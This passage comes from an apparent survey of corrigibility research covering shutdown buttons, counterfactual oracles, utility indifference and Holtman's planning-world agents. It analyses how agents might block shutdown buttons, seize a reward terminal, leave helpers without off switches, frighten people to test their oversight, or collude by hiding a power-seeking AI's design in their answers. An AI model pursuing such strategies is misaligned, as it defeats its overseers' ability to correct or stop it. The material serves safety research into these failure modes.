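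It also protects them less if the robot can influence who gets checked. Suppose that, before anyone arrives, the robot can choose whether the human checks 1% of everybody, or 2% of the people who look adult and nobody else. The overall probability of a check is 1% in both cases, so Z is unriggable. But like the chess agent, the robot can choose what the event is correlated with. It prefers the second arrangement, which raises its effective reward from 1/6 to 1/3. It then has no reason to refuse wristbands or drinks to people who look like minors, because the human will never check them. The definition with Y0 and Y1 rules this case out, because the second arrangement raises the probability that the human checks an adult from 1/200 to 1/150, which makes Y1 riggable.

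### What would have happened under a default policy

The paper's alternative, the policy counterfactual, needs no rare event. The designers choose a default policy π0, and the agent works out whether B would have happened if it had followed π0 from the beginning. If s stands for the initial state of the world, including anything the agent doesn't yet know, then the new event Y has the probability

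P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(B | s; π0), summed over the possible initial states s.

The agent can act to learn more about s but cannot change s, so Y is unriggable. Suppose the default policy would give wristbands to all adults and no minors. The robot then earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whether or not they are wearing a wristband. Serving someone who looks adult is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Finding out their age first is worth only 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the robot decides by appearance.

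An obvious default is to do nothing, and another is to follow a fixed script for finding out what people want. Neither gives people much control over the agent later. Suppose an agent with a shutdown button, whose default is to do nothing, causes serious damage and the overseers press the button. The agent infers that they probably wouldn't have pressed it if it had done nothing, so it carries on. The causal counterfactual reward avoids this because the agent responds to the actual state of the button.

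Armstrong and colleagues tested a default policy in a small simulated grid. An agent can collect money, worth 10 if it ought to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it ought to be a doctor, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by whichever parent it asks first, and values both careers at half weight if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to ask its mother, so it pursues the career she would have named.

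| The agent's prior beliefs | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids asking and takes the money. In the third, it asks its father because he is nearer. The experiment scores both agents by the mother's answer. This scoring is correct only because the designers made asking her the default. If they had made asking the father the default, the standard agent's choice in the third case would have been ideal.

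### Why a forced button is different

A human check is a random event that determines B, but it does not work like do(B=b). That intervention would put a wristband on someone regardless of age, so the wristband would tell the robot nothing. The check replaces the robot's guess with the attendee's ID, and B becomes a perfect guide to the fact it is supposed to track. Taylor's die has the opposite effect. If the robot gives wristbands to the people who look adult, the probabilities are:

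| | Before seeing B | Actual, after seeing B | Effective, after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attendee is an adult, given a wristband | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The overseers saw misbehaviour, given a press | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The robot's effective beliefs are still wrong. It would accept a bet that wins 1 unit if somebody with a wristband is an adult and loses 3 units if they are a minor, even though it would lose about a third of a unit on average. But its mistake is to trust the wristbands too much, which is fairly harmless for a robot that is supposed to obey them.

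People also behave normally in the worlds that count for the robot. They have chosen to check someone's ID, as they do for one attendee in a hundred, and nothing has stopped them from doing what they wanted, whereas a button that fails to go down does stop them.

The earlier version of Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper used a randomly forced button as its example of a causal counterfactual. If the overseers want to press the button, the agent would devote half its efforts to preparing for a world in which they try and fail. That version called this a slight flaw, but it is more serious because the button generally doesn't meet the independence condition in the later proof.

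Let Y0 be the event that the mechanism holds the button up, with a probability of one in a million, and let R0 be the agent's normal goal, Ua. Taylor's second objection, from *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, supplies the test case. With the same numbers as before, people try to press the button with probability 0.135 and destroy the agent if it sticks, which cuts Ua from 10 to 0. After the time for pressing has passed, the button is still up:

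| | Actual beliefs | Given Y0 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tried to press the button and failed | 0.00000016 | 0.135 |
| Expected Ua | almost 10 | 8.65 |
| Gain in Ua from being safe against attack | 0.0000016 | 1.35 |

If Y0 and Ua were independent, both columns would give the same expected Ua. An ordinary maximiser of Ua would not give up 1 unit to defend itself, but this agent would. The theorem's condition fails here, and so does its conclusion, because the agent doesn't act as a maximiser of Ua with accurate beliefs would, even though the button is permanently up.

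Independence can fail even if people calmly accept a stuck button. Let Y1 be the event that the mechanism pushes the button down, and suppose that Ub, the agent's goal after a press, includes winnings from the bet on whether the overseers saw misbehaviour. That bet is worth 0.6 given Y1 but about −1.7 given any press. The condition in the earlier version also fails. If the mechanism pushes the button with probability ε, then after a press the probability that the mechanism pushed it is about 7.4ε. This becomes 20ε if the agent learns that the overseers saw nothing, and 1.1ε if it learns that they saw misbehaviour.

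Designers can avoid the problem with Ub by choosing a shutdown goal that doesn't depend on what the overseers saw. They have less freedom with Ua, because it is the goal they built the agent to pursue. Almost any such goal is harder to achieve if people destroy the agent, so whether Ua meets its condition depends on how people would react to a button that won't go down.

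## The oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

People can usually manage without a single answer from a machine, whereas they may turn to drastic measures if a shutdown button is stuck. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turned Armstrong's 2010 idea of occasionally erasing an AI's answer into a complete design called the counterfactual oracle. This oracle chooses its answers as if nobody would read them.

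### A score for a hidden answer

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. A clever enough oracle might still talk people into releasing it. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's release and that release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward maximiser would give that answer.

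People ask the counterfactual oracle for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and it answers with a number o. A random device that the oracle cannot influence then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. But with a small probability there is an erasure event, E, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F to emerge, and gives the oracle a reward S(F, o) that depends on how good the answer was. The whole reward is

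R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The target variable B is whether anyone reads the answer, and the constant C is zero.

S has to make honesty the best policy. A proper scoring rule is a function whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard family of such rules, one for every strictly convex, differentiable function g:

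S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

If the oracle's expectation of F is m, its expected score is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is g(m) when o = m and lower otherwise. With g(o) = o², the rule becomes F² − (F − o)², and an oracle that cannot affect F maximises its expected score by minimising its expected squared error.

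The oracle's expected reward for an answer o is then

```
E[R; o] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E; o]
        = P(E) · ( g(o) + (E[F | E; o] − o) · g′(o) )
        = P(E) · ( g(o) + (E[F | E] − o) · g′(o) )       nobody reads o
```

so the best answer is o = E[F | E]. The last step is possible because a hidden answer cannot influence F, which means that E[F | E; o] is the same for every o. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle earns nothing when people read it, and usually a poor score when they don't.

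Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the design to several questions at once by adding the scores. They also show how to ask for the most likely value of a variable together with its probability. If the oracle names a value with probability p and reports p honestly, its expected score is g(p), so when g is increasing it names the value with the highest probability.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its input is a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 for the company in question and a 0 for each of the others. If an erasure hides the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the public sees the prediction, investors and customers respond to it, and the company earns 70% of 26 − i plus 60% of the predicted profit.

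Company 20 earns 6 if nobody sees a prediction. If the network predicts 6 and the public sees it, the company earns 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8. A prediction that comes true after publication has to satisfy

o = 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · o,

which gives o = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people have read it.

| Prediction for company 20 | Profit if hidden | Squared error | Profit if published | Squared error |
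|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its mean squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not in published ones. More training would not have helped, because a perfectly trained network predicts k for a company that earns k when the prediction is erased, and that company earns 1.3k when the prediction is published. If every company comes up equally often, the mean squared error in published episodes settles at about 19. The experiment confirms that training on erased episodes teaches the network to predict E[F | E]. It does not test safety, because a network this simple could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

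An oracle that minimised its squared error on published answers would choose 10.5. The form of the scoring rule also matters once people read the answers. In an erasure, the rules −(F − o)² and F² − (F − o)² are equivalent because the oracle cannot influence F², but after publication it can. For company 20, the second rule then gives 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as o increases, so the oracle would predict the highest profit it could express and be badly wrong.

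A system can reach a self-confirming prediction without planning. If a network predicts 6, observes 7.8, learns to predict 7.8, observes 8.88 and so on, its predictions approach 10.5. In a discussion of Armstrong's work on oracles, Christiano accepted that ordinary training converges to such a fixed point, but asked why that was bad. It is hardly bad for company 20, since 10.5 is a correct forecast and the company benefits from it.

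The danger is greater when several answers would confirm themselves. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, so 0.1 would come true if announced, as would 0.8 or 0.9. Accuracy cannot settle which one an oracle should report, so the oracle's choice decides the founder's prospects. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong warns that a prediction could also lead people into strategies they would never have thought of. Whether an AI would make such a prediction depends on how strongly the prediction confirms itself and whether the AI can find it. A counterfactual oracle cannot choose among self-confirming answers, because E[F | E] has only one value.

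### Life after an erasure

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so a forecast that assumes she never will is not about her situation. The forecast may be useless for a question such as whether she will be more confident next week.

How much this objection matters depends on the question. It matters little for weather forecasts, because reading one doesn't change the weather. For some other questions, people need a forecast that assumes nobody will read it. Suppose people would respond to a flood warning by opening the gates of a dam, which would prevent the flood. Then no published yes-or-no forecast can come true, because people would prevent the flood if warned and let it happen if told there was no danger. The counterfactual oracle would still report that there will be a flood if nobody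 acts.

People can also ask twice. An entry in Armstrong's 2019 contest proposed having an oracle predict a political debate, using the prediction to prepare a candidate, and then asking for a new prediction. For company 20, people could publish the first answer, 6, then ask again and keep the second answer private. The second oracle assumes that the public has seen the 6 and that nobody will see its own answer, so it answers 7.8. This is correct as long as the people who read it do nothing to affect the profit.

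Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values instead of a single one. Under certain conditions, this set is an interval. One end is what would happen without an answer, which is what a counterfactual oracle reports. The other end is the self-confirming value that someone would reach by starting from the first and repeatedly updating the forecast. For company 20, the same rule would give an interval from 6 to 10.5.

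The question must also have a definite answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can give a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure and the automated system learns the result. The people who run the oracle therefore have to pay for a trial whenever the random device hides an answer.

What people must not do after an erasure is ask another oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle would foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The company example shows how much this matters:

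| After an erasure, people | The first oracle's answer for company 20 |
|---|---|
| ask nobody else | 6 |
| ask one more oracle, then give up | about 7.8 |
| keep asking until they get an answer | 10.5 |

In the last case, the first oracle expects some later oracle to publish an answer o′, so it predicts 4.2 + 0.6o′. The later oracle reasons the same way. If they all give the same answer, it must be 10.5, and the erasures achieve nothing.

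In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that predicts what would happen if it did not exist. An important question is evidence that people badly want an answer, so the oracle expects them to build another counterfactual oracle and ask that one. The second oracle expects the same of a third, and so on, until the answers reach a fixed point. This chain can form without anyone planning it. One reader suggested that oracles should instead assume that nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions. That would break the chain, but a random device attached to one oracle cannot make the assumption true.

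A promise not to ask again is easier to keep than Taylor's promise to leave a misbehaving agent alone after its button sticks. Erasures can also be fairly common, perhaps one answer in a hundred, so people can get used to them. A participant in the contest suggested that a business that depends on the answers could insure against losing one. Even so, people who lose a forecast during a crisis will be tempted to ask again, and a capable oracle will account for how strong that temptation is.

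Some recent proposals keep the hypothetical and drop the random device. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), citing Armstrong and O'Rourke, describes a predictor with no goals of its own. It suggests asking how likely an event would be if the predictor's output had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. The paper acknowledges that if this hypothetical contradicts everything in the training data, any probability would count as a valid answer. Real erasures avoid this problem because they sometimes happen, so the predictor can learn what follows them. A second copy of the predictor would judge whether showing people the first copy's answer could do harm. This check is useful because an answer can be dangerous even if the oracle's goal doesn't favour dangerous answers.

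*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats a published prediction as an intervention instead of assuming that nobody sees it. In another variant, Koen Holtman's oracle, erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning.

### Learning from the answers nobody reads

The probability of an erasure matters a great deal to a system that has to learn, because only erased episodes provide feedback, but it makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser with accurate beliefs. If the companies in the experiment come up at random, it takes about 100 erased episodes on average before each has appeared at least once. That requires about 10,000 questions if the erasure probability is 1%, and about 100 million if it is one in a million. Markets that pay out only on randomly chosen decisions have a similar problem.

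While it is still learning, the oracle gives poor answers, and people read nearly all of them. Someone in the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that an oracle trying random answers might find one that persuades people to release it. If erasures were as rare as such answers, people would probably read a persuasive answer before the oracle had learned much. Another participant thought that the chance of producing a persuasive message at random was infinitesimal, and that nothing would push the oracle towards one. This seems right for random text, but it is less reassuring if the oracle has already learned to write well.

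The discussion also covered how the zero rewards can mislead a learner. Suppose the score is minus the squared error. The oracle gives a fairly good answer in an erased episode and receives −1, then gives a terrible answer in an ordinary episode and receives 0. A learner that compares the two rewards will prefer the terrible answer. With enough data, better answers will have higher average rewards, but if the erasure probability is 1%, the differences between the averages are a hundred times smaller than the differences between the scores. The designers can avoid the problem by skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment.

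With that change, the design looks much like ordinary machine learning. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, makes the comparison in detail. The oracle learns from examples with known answers, called labels, and its own output cannot affect them. It never stops learning, so it can adapt as the world changes. An erasure means that the current episode has been randomly selected for training. Replying to a question from Christiano in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) had already concluded that the design doesn't depend on a reward function and could use a simple sequence predictor instead.

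Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* gives a reason to select training episodes at random during use, rather than train the oracle on past data in a sealed environment and then stop. Training during use keeps the data in line with current conditions. The selection happens after the system has answered, so any question might turn out to be a training question, and a system that cannot predict the selection cannot behave well only in training. This guarantee covers only what the system knows when it answers. The consequences still differ, since company 20 earns 6 in a training episode and 7.8 in an ordinary one.

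A sensible compromise would be to train the oracle on past data first and then use occasional erasures to keep it up to date, as someone suggested in the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*. This would reduce the number of lost answers and the time people spend reading a half-trained system's output.

Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to call the design safe. One reason is that training may produce a system with a different goal than the designers intended. Another is that a hostile government or AI might later gain control of the training signal. An oracle that foresaw such a takeover could give answers that benefited whoever would score them.

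Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the oracle might tamper with the scoring system, which is itself a physical machine. A random device that keeps people from reading the answer would not prevent this. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not favour tampering, because it adjusts the oracle to fit the labels it is given. Dai then noticed that even an oracle that wanted to match the true label might try to change the label. The designers need an oracle that minimises its error while acting as though it had no influence over the label, even if it could break out and change it. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training would reliably produce one.

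### Asking what people would have done

Armstrong's *Contest* offered $1,000 in 2019 for safe and useful questions to ask a counterfactual oracle or a "low-bandwidth" one, which has to choose from a short list of answers. In his own example, a funder has to choose among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will back two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare the results. The oracle then picks the team that would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. It can answer only because the funder is willing to carry out the comparison.

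Dai won the prize for the best questions to a counterfactual oracle. One entry asked the oracle to predict the most highly rated posts on an AI safety forum over a future period. After an erasure, researchers would write the posts as usual, and the automated system would measure how closely the prediction matched them. Without an erasure, the researchers would get the posts without having to write them. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions all worked along these lines, with the oracle reporting what people would have achieved had they done the work. The erasures, otherwise a nuisance, help define the question, because the oracle describes a world where people couldn't read its answer and had to do the work themselves.

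Other entries were more ambitious. Dai also proposed turning the oracle into an agent by having it predict what a committee would recommend doing next, and then doing that. Another entry had people answer hard questions by asking the same oracle simpler ones. After an erasure, a person would write an answer with the oracle's help, and the system would compare it with the oracle's hidden answer.

But that person reads the oracle's answers to the simpler questions. One commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. If the person repeated it, the hidden answer would match perfectly. The designers could withhold the reward unless erasures also hid the answers to all the simpler questions, but people would then have to do all the work themselves. If each question led to ten others for five levels, they would have to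 answer 111,111 questions. The probability that independent chance events would hide so many answers is negligible.

### Oracles that read one another's worlds

Even if nobody consults a second oracle after an erasure, other people may already be using one. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagined several groups, each with its own counterfactual oracle and its own random device. When one group's device hides a forecast, the public still sees the other groups' forecasts, so each oracle learns from a world in which other predictions are published.

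Suppose that two groups forecast the profit of company 20, that each hides 1% of its forecasts, and that one published forecast affects the profit as much as two identical ones. When the first group's forecast is hidden, there is a 99% chance that the public sees the second group's forecast, o. Since both oracles are in the same position, each gives an answer that satisfies

o = 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6 · o) + 0.01 · 6,

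or about 10.4. Neither oracle is trying to manipulate anyone, but together they give almost the same answer as an oracle that nobody ever silences. If both groups used the same random device in the same way, all the forecasts would disappear together and the answer would be 6 again.

Oracles might also coordinate deliberately. Each oracle can be rewarded only in worlds where nobody reads its answer, but in those worlds people probably read the other's. Each can therefore help the other while giving up almost no reward. It hides in its answer the design of an AI that will seize power and arrange events so that the other oracle's hidden prediction turns out exactly right. The resulting disaster happens in worlds where someone reads the answer containing the design, and the oracle that gave that answer gets no reward in those worlds anyway.

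Suppose an honest answer earns an average score of 0.80 in an erasure, a perfect one earns 1, and hiding the design in an answer lowers its score by 0.01. Ignoring the rare cases where both answers disappear, the first oracle's average score in an erasure is:

| | The other oracle is honest | The other oracle hides a design |
|---|---|---|
| The first is honest | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The first hides a design | 0.79 | 0.99 |

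An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes does 0.01 better by staying honest, whatever the other does, so two such oracles both stay honest. But if each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, they may treat their decisions as linked, compare 0.99 with 0.80, and both hide the design.

Building one oracle to consider only causal effects may not be enough, because the new AI could inspect the hidden answer and help only an oracle that had kept its side of the bargain. If the first oracle were sure the other would hide a design, it would then get 0.99 for doing the same and only 0.80 for being honest. One remedy is to build an oracle that first works out how the others would act if it gave some fixed default answer, then chooses its own answer as though theirs were already settled. No other oracle would then gain by offering it a bargain. A shared random device would also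 remove the opportunity, since neither oracle's answer would reach anyone in the worlds the other cared about. But everyone running an oracle would have to agree to use the device, including those less careful about safety.

A participant in Armstrong's contest proposed that, after an erasure, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, which the oracle would try to predict. The participant then realised that this could be dangerous even with one perfectly honest oracle, because a hostile AI might take power during that week and write the message itself. The oracle would accurately predict that message and deliver it to people in a world where the takeover had not yet happened. If people also used oracles to write the message, it could come from much further in the future, passed back from one oracle to the next.

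Dai noted that the hostile AI would have to care about gaining power in a world other than its own, where the erasure had not occurred. The participants also found a way to stop messages from travelling back through a series of oracles. Whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days, so any message it predicts comes from people who have had no help from oracles. A hostile AI that arises within those N days could still write the message, so forecasts over shorter periods are safer. The same risk applies to Dai's forum posts, some of which an AI might have written.

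## Shutdown designs that write the intervention into the agent's model

Erasing an answer at random withholds it from the people who asked for it, and letting a die roll jam a shutdown button makes the button slightly less reliable. Some designs avoid both problems by replacing the random device with a change to the agent's model of the world. The agent learns the model, its program changes one part of a copy, and the agent chooses the action that works best in the changed copy.

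### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes the learning world, where the agent really acts, from the planning world, which the agent simulates. The agent records its observations in the learning world and learns from them how its surroundings respond to its actions. At every time step, it uses what it has learned to build a new planning world that starts from the current state, works out the best policy for that world, and takes the policy's first action. Most agents need this simulation to be as accurate as possible, but Holtman's agents use one that is inaccurate in a way the designers chose.

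One of these agents has a stop button and an operating mode, which the button changes from "go" to "stop":

```
mode = go:     take the best action in the planning world
mode = stop:   do nothing from now on
```

The planning world leaves out the operating mode, so people there can still press the button, but the agent keeps acting. If the target variable B is whether the command reaches the agent, this edit is do(B=0). In the running example, blocking the button is worth 1.35 to an ordinary agent. In the planning world, the agent receives 10 whether or not anybody presses the button, so blocking it is worth nothing. Fallenstein's unreliable wire had a similar effect, but the agent could ruin itself by betting that the wire would fail, whereas the planning world has no such failure to bet on.

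Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the real machine. Only the agent in the planning world pursues the reward, and its button is harmless. The real machine just carries out the chosen actions. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a clever agent would realise that the button prevents it from earning its reward and would remove it. A reward function that gives 1 for every action the real machine's program prescribes would make the machine rational, but any behaviour can be made rational this way.

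Having two worlds also addresses a worry Armstrong raised in 2010, that an AI with an edited prior might notice the tampering or encounter an event it considers impossible. Holtman's agent keeps an accurate record and learned model, and it replaces the edited simulation at the next step. If somebody presses the real button, that doesn't contradict anything the agent has learned.

The agent may still have indirect reasons to control the button. In Holtman's example, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening to kill everyone who refuses to help. In its simulation, people are more likely to give in if it has already blocked their access to the button. If overseers would always reach the button first, the plan fails in the simulation and the agent drops it. If the plan would probably work, a further safeguard may help by stopping the agent whenever its expected utility in the planning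 world rises above a set limit. A sudden rise suggests that the agent has found a way to become much more powerful. But the safeguard would not stop a plan that succeeds without raising expected utility above the limit.

People in the planning world also discover that their controls don't work, as they do when Taylor's die holds the button up. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, people without working controls ended up physically attacking the agent. A designer could give the people in the planning world powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose any fight and doesn't start one. Holtman warns that this may make some agents more dangerous, presumably because they would prepare harder for an attack. The designer could instead remove from the planning world some weapons that people really have, so that the agent doesn't plan to deal with them.

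### Correcting the goal through a terminal

The same method can protect a more flexible control than a stop button. Holtman describes an input terminal through which people send the agent a new reward function whenever they find a mistake in the old one. An agent with an accurate planning world would score each future step by whatever function the terminal supplied at that step. If it could either make 10 paperclips now or spend the step entering a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step, it would enter the new function. It would also fight people for control of the terminal, even with only a 1% chance of winning.

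Holtman's safer agent scores every future step in its planning world by the function now on the terminal. Entering the huge function would therefore lose it 10 paperclips and gain it nothing. If people enter a new function themselves, the agent uses it the next time it plans. An earlier agent of Holtman's, which added a balancing term to its reward as in utility indifference, behaves the same way. A designer can therefore produce this behaviour by correcting the utility function or by editing the model, much as one of Armstrong's commenters suggested in 2010. The edited model makes it easier to see why the agent is indifferent. The agent has no reason to influence the terminal's signal if no chain of arrows runs from its decisions through that signal to its reward.

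This covers the signal but not the terminal, which contains metal that the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent scrap metal that is easier to get. The agent might also build a second agent to help it. A stop button does nothing useful in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to give its helper one. If people then stop the first agent, the helper may keep working, which Holtman regards as an unsolved problem.

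### An oracle that plans for a blank screen

Holtman's counterfactual oracle can only display text on a screen. In its planning world, the screen is always blank. The oracle chooses the text that best predicts what happens in that world, then displays it in the real one. Because answers are erased only in the planning world, this oracle can answer every question, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle loses an answer at every erasure.

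For company 20 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the right answer is again 6, the profit if nobody sees a forecast. But the oracle has to learn this without observing a blank screen. When the public reads a forecast o, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6o. An oracle that had published several forecasts could work out this formula, but could not use it to find the profit when nobody sees a forecast. Setting o to zero gives 4.2, which is the profit when the public reads a forecast of zero.

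A real erasure would supply the missing observation. Holtman suggests that days when people asked about something else could also supply it. If the public read a forecast for company 3 and company 20 then earned 6, the oracle can use that 6 as the observation. This works only if the forecast for company 3 did not affect company 20's earnings. If the two companies compete, a favorable forecast for company 3 might draw investors away from company 20.

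The oracle also has to predict what people would do if they saw a blank screen. Holtman repeats Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning that the oracle's answers become harder to interpret if those people would consult a second oracle. Real erasures give people practice in doing without an answer, and give the oracle evidence about whether they manage it. With simulated erasures, nobody ever has to keep a promise not to ask again, and the funder in Armstrong's contest never has to pay for the promised test of two research teams after an erasure. A capable oracle may therefore doubt that the test would take place, and then it has no result to predict.

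### Intervening on what people want

*Stop button*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer called tailcalled, applies the intervention to people instead of to the button or the agent. The target variable is whether anybody tries to press the button. A mechanism inside the button could not force this variable, but a program can set it in a model. The AI's utility has two parts:

```
U =  1 if the AI shuts down, supposing that somebody tries to press the button
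   + the value of its ordinary goal V, supposing that nobody tries
```

The AI evaluates each plan under both suppositions. If it locks the button away, people who try to press it fail, and the first part falls. If it presses the button itself, it loses the second part. It has no reason to manipulate anybody, because the suppositions fix what people try to do. When it calculates V, nobody tries to press a stuck button, so it doesn't have to prepare for people who resort to bombs instead.

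For example, suppose V ranges from 0 to 1, people who try to press the button succeed 95% of the time, and something accidentally presses an unlocked button 1% of the time.

| The AI | Shuts down if somebody tries | V if nobody tries | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the button alone | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.94 |
| locks the button away | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| presses the button at once | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| watches people and presses the button for them | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

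The last row shows a flaw that *Stop button* acknowledges. The AI has a reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want to stop it. It also has a reason to keep them alive, possibly in terrible conditions, because they can't press the button if they are dead. The threat of shutdown gives it no reason to please people. If its prospects under V fell below about 0.05, an AI that could choose only among the first three rows would press the button itself, which is wasteful but fairly harmless.

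A more serious flaw is that the AI has no reason to connect its helpers to the button. *Stop button* describes an AI that stops when people ask, while its drones go on to kill everyone and turn the world into paperclips. This outcome scores highly on both parts of U. The AI also has a slight reason to delegate its work, because a helper without a button can't be stopped by an accidental press.

It is also unclear whose wishes should count. If "nobody tries" covers all of humanity, the AI may continue only with everyone's consent. The phrase could instead cover only the people nearby, but there may be none.

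### Would the AI frighten people to test them?

*Stop button* proposes training the AI in simulations in which the designers control what people want. In half of them somebody eventually tries to stop the AI, and in the other half nobody does, regardless of how the AI acts. Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem, objected at length in the comments.

Soares described an AI that has poor prospects on Monday and finds the button attractive. It doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because only an intervention on their wishes counts. On Tuesday it starts building a machine to kill everyone, and people run for the button. Soares asked why the AI wouldn't lock the doors, since these people want to stop it for ordinary reasons and not because of an intervention. The author replied that the AI has no special way to detect interventions. In the simulations,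 people sometimes try to stop it just after it has done something alarming, and it loses utility if it has locked the doors.

Soares then suggested that the AI would benefit from knowing early which kind of simulation it was in, and could find out by frightening people. If they didn't reach for the button, the AI could infer that something was holding them back and pursue V without worrying about shutdown. The author agreed that the AI would want to know, but argued that frightening people would reveal nothing, because their wishes never depend on its behaviour in training.

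Who is right depends on what the intervention does. It might stop people from pressing the button in half the simulations and let them react naturally in the rest. People who react naturally press with probability 0.135 on an ordinary day, and perhaps 0.99 if the AI frightens them. After an ordinary day without a press, the AI still gives a probability of 0.46 to people being free to stop it. After a frightening day without a press, that falls to 0.01, so the AI can learn a lot by frightening people. If the intervention instead fixes people's wishes in all the simulations, they are equally likely to press whether or not the AI frightens them, and the AI learns nothing by doing so. The proposal requires the second kind of intervention, which the comments make clearer than the original post did.

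Soares's more lasting objection was that training would not guarantee the AI's behaviour in the real world, where no intervention is in force and people do try to stop machines that frighten them. Soares thought that a capable AI would work out during training that ordinary physics explained everything except a strange force acting on people's wishes. Once it was running in the real world, it would notice that the force had gone. It might then stop people from shutting it down while it waited for the force to return, or pursue some other goal it had picked up during training.

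The author replied that a neural network might learn an exception for people's wish to stop it, because every training example would support the exception. The author also argued that an AI that shuts down soon after people turn against it has little time to notice anything odd. This second reply is partly convincing, because people who are content look much the same with or without an intervention. But a capable AI could notice something odd before anyone threatens it, by reading about how people have treated other machines. The author later admitted underestimating this objection.

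The problem comes from training the AI inside edited worlds. An agent that edits a copy of an accurate model each time it plans, as Holtman's does, already knows that no intervention is in force. On Tuesday it would see that locked doors lower the first part of U, so it would leave them open. A physical rare event also avoids the problem, because no observation lets an agent with Taylor's die rule out the possibility it cares about, that the die moved the button.

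Soares ended by praising one idea in the proposal, that an AI has no reason to hide its purposes from people if it assumes its actions don't affect whether they want to shut it down. But Soares noted that anyone could win money from such an AI by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it becomes frightening. In Soares's example, the AI would happily accept a $100,000 bet that it could do something very unsafe without anybody stopping it.

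In *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (December 2021), the same author concluded that the objection is serious for anything more complicated than a stop button. In the post's example, an AI orders food for a meetup. In training, the designers secretly choose a food, make people ask for it at random moments, and reward the AI for bringing it. The AI learns to treat these requests as evidence of the secret choice. Outside training, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. The AI may conclude that they are only reacting to its suggestions, in which case their objections are not evidence about the secret choice and it has no reason to respect them.

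Objections sometimes follow suggestions by coincidence in training, and the AI is penalised if it ignores them. But long runs of these coincidences are rare. If one objection in twenty comes just after a suggestion, five in a row do so about once in 3.2 million cases. An AI that listened to the first four objections and ignored the rest would therefore lose almost nothing in training. A stop button requires the AI to respond only once, but the author knew of no solution that would extend to continuous control.

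### Two subagents with a veto

The helper problem is one of the main targets of a later LessWrong post by johnswentworth (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. It uses the simple two-step model from 2015. The agent consists of two subagents, each with its own goal and its own edited model:

```
subagent 1 maximises  E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations]
subagent 2 maximises  E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations]
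```

The goal u1 rewards ordinary work and u2 rewards shutting down. The subagents have to agree on every action, and if either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead.

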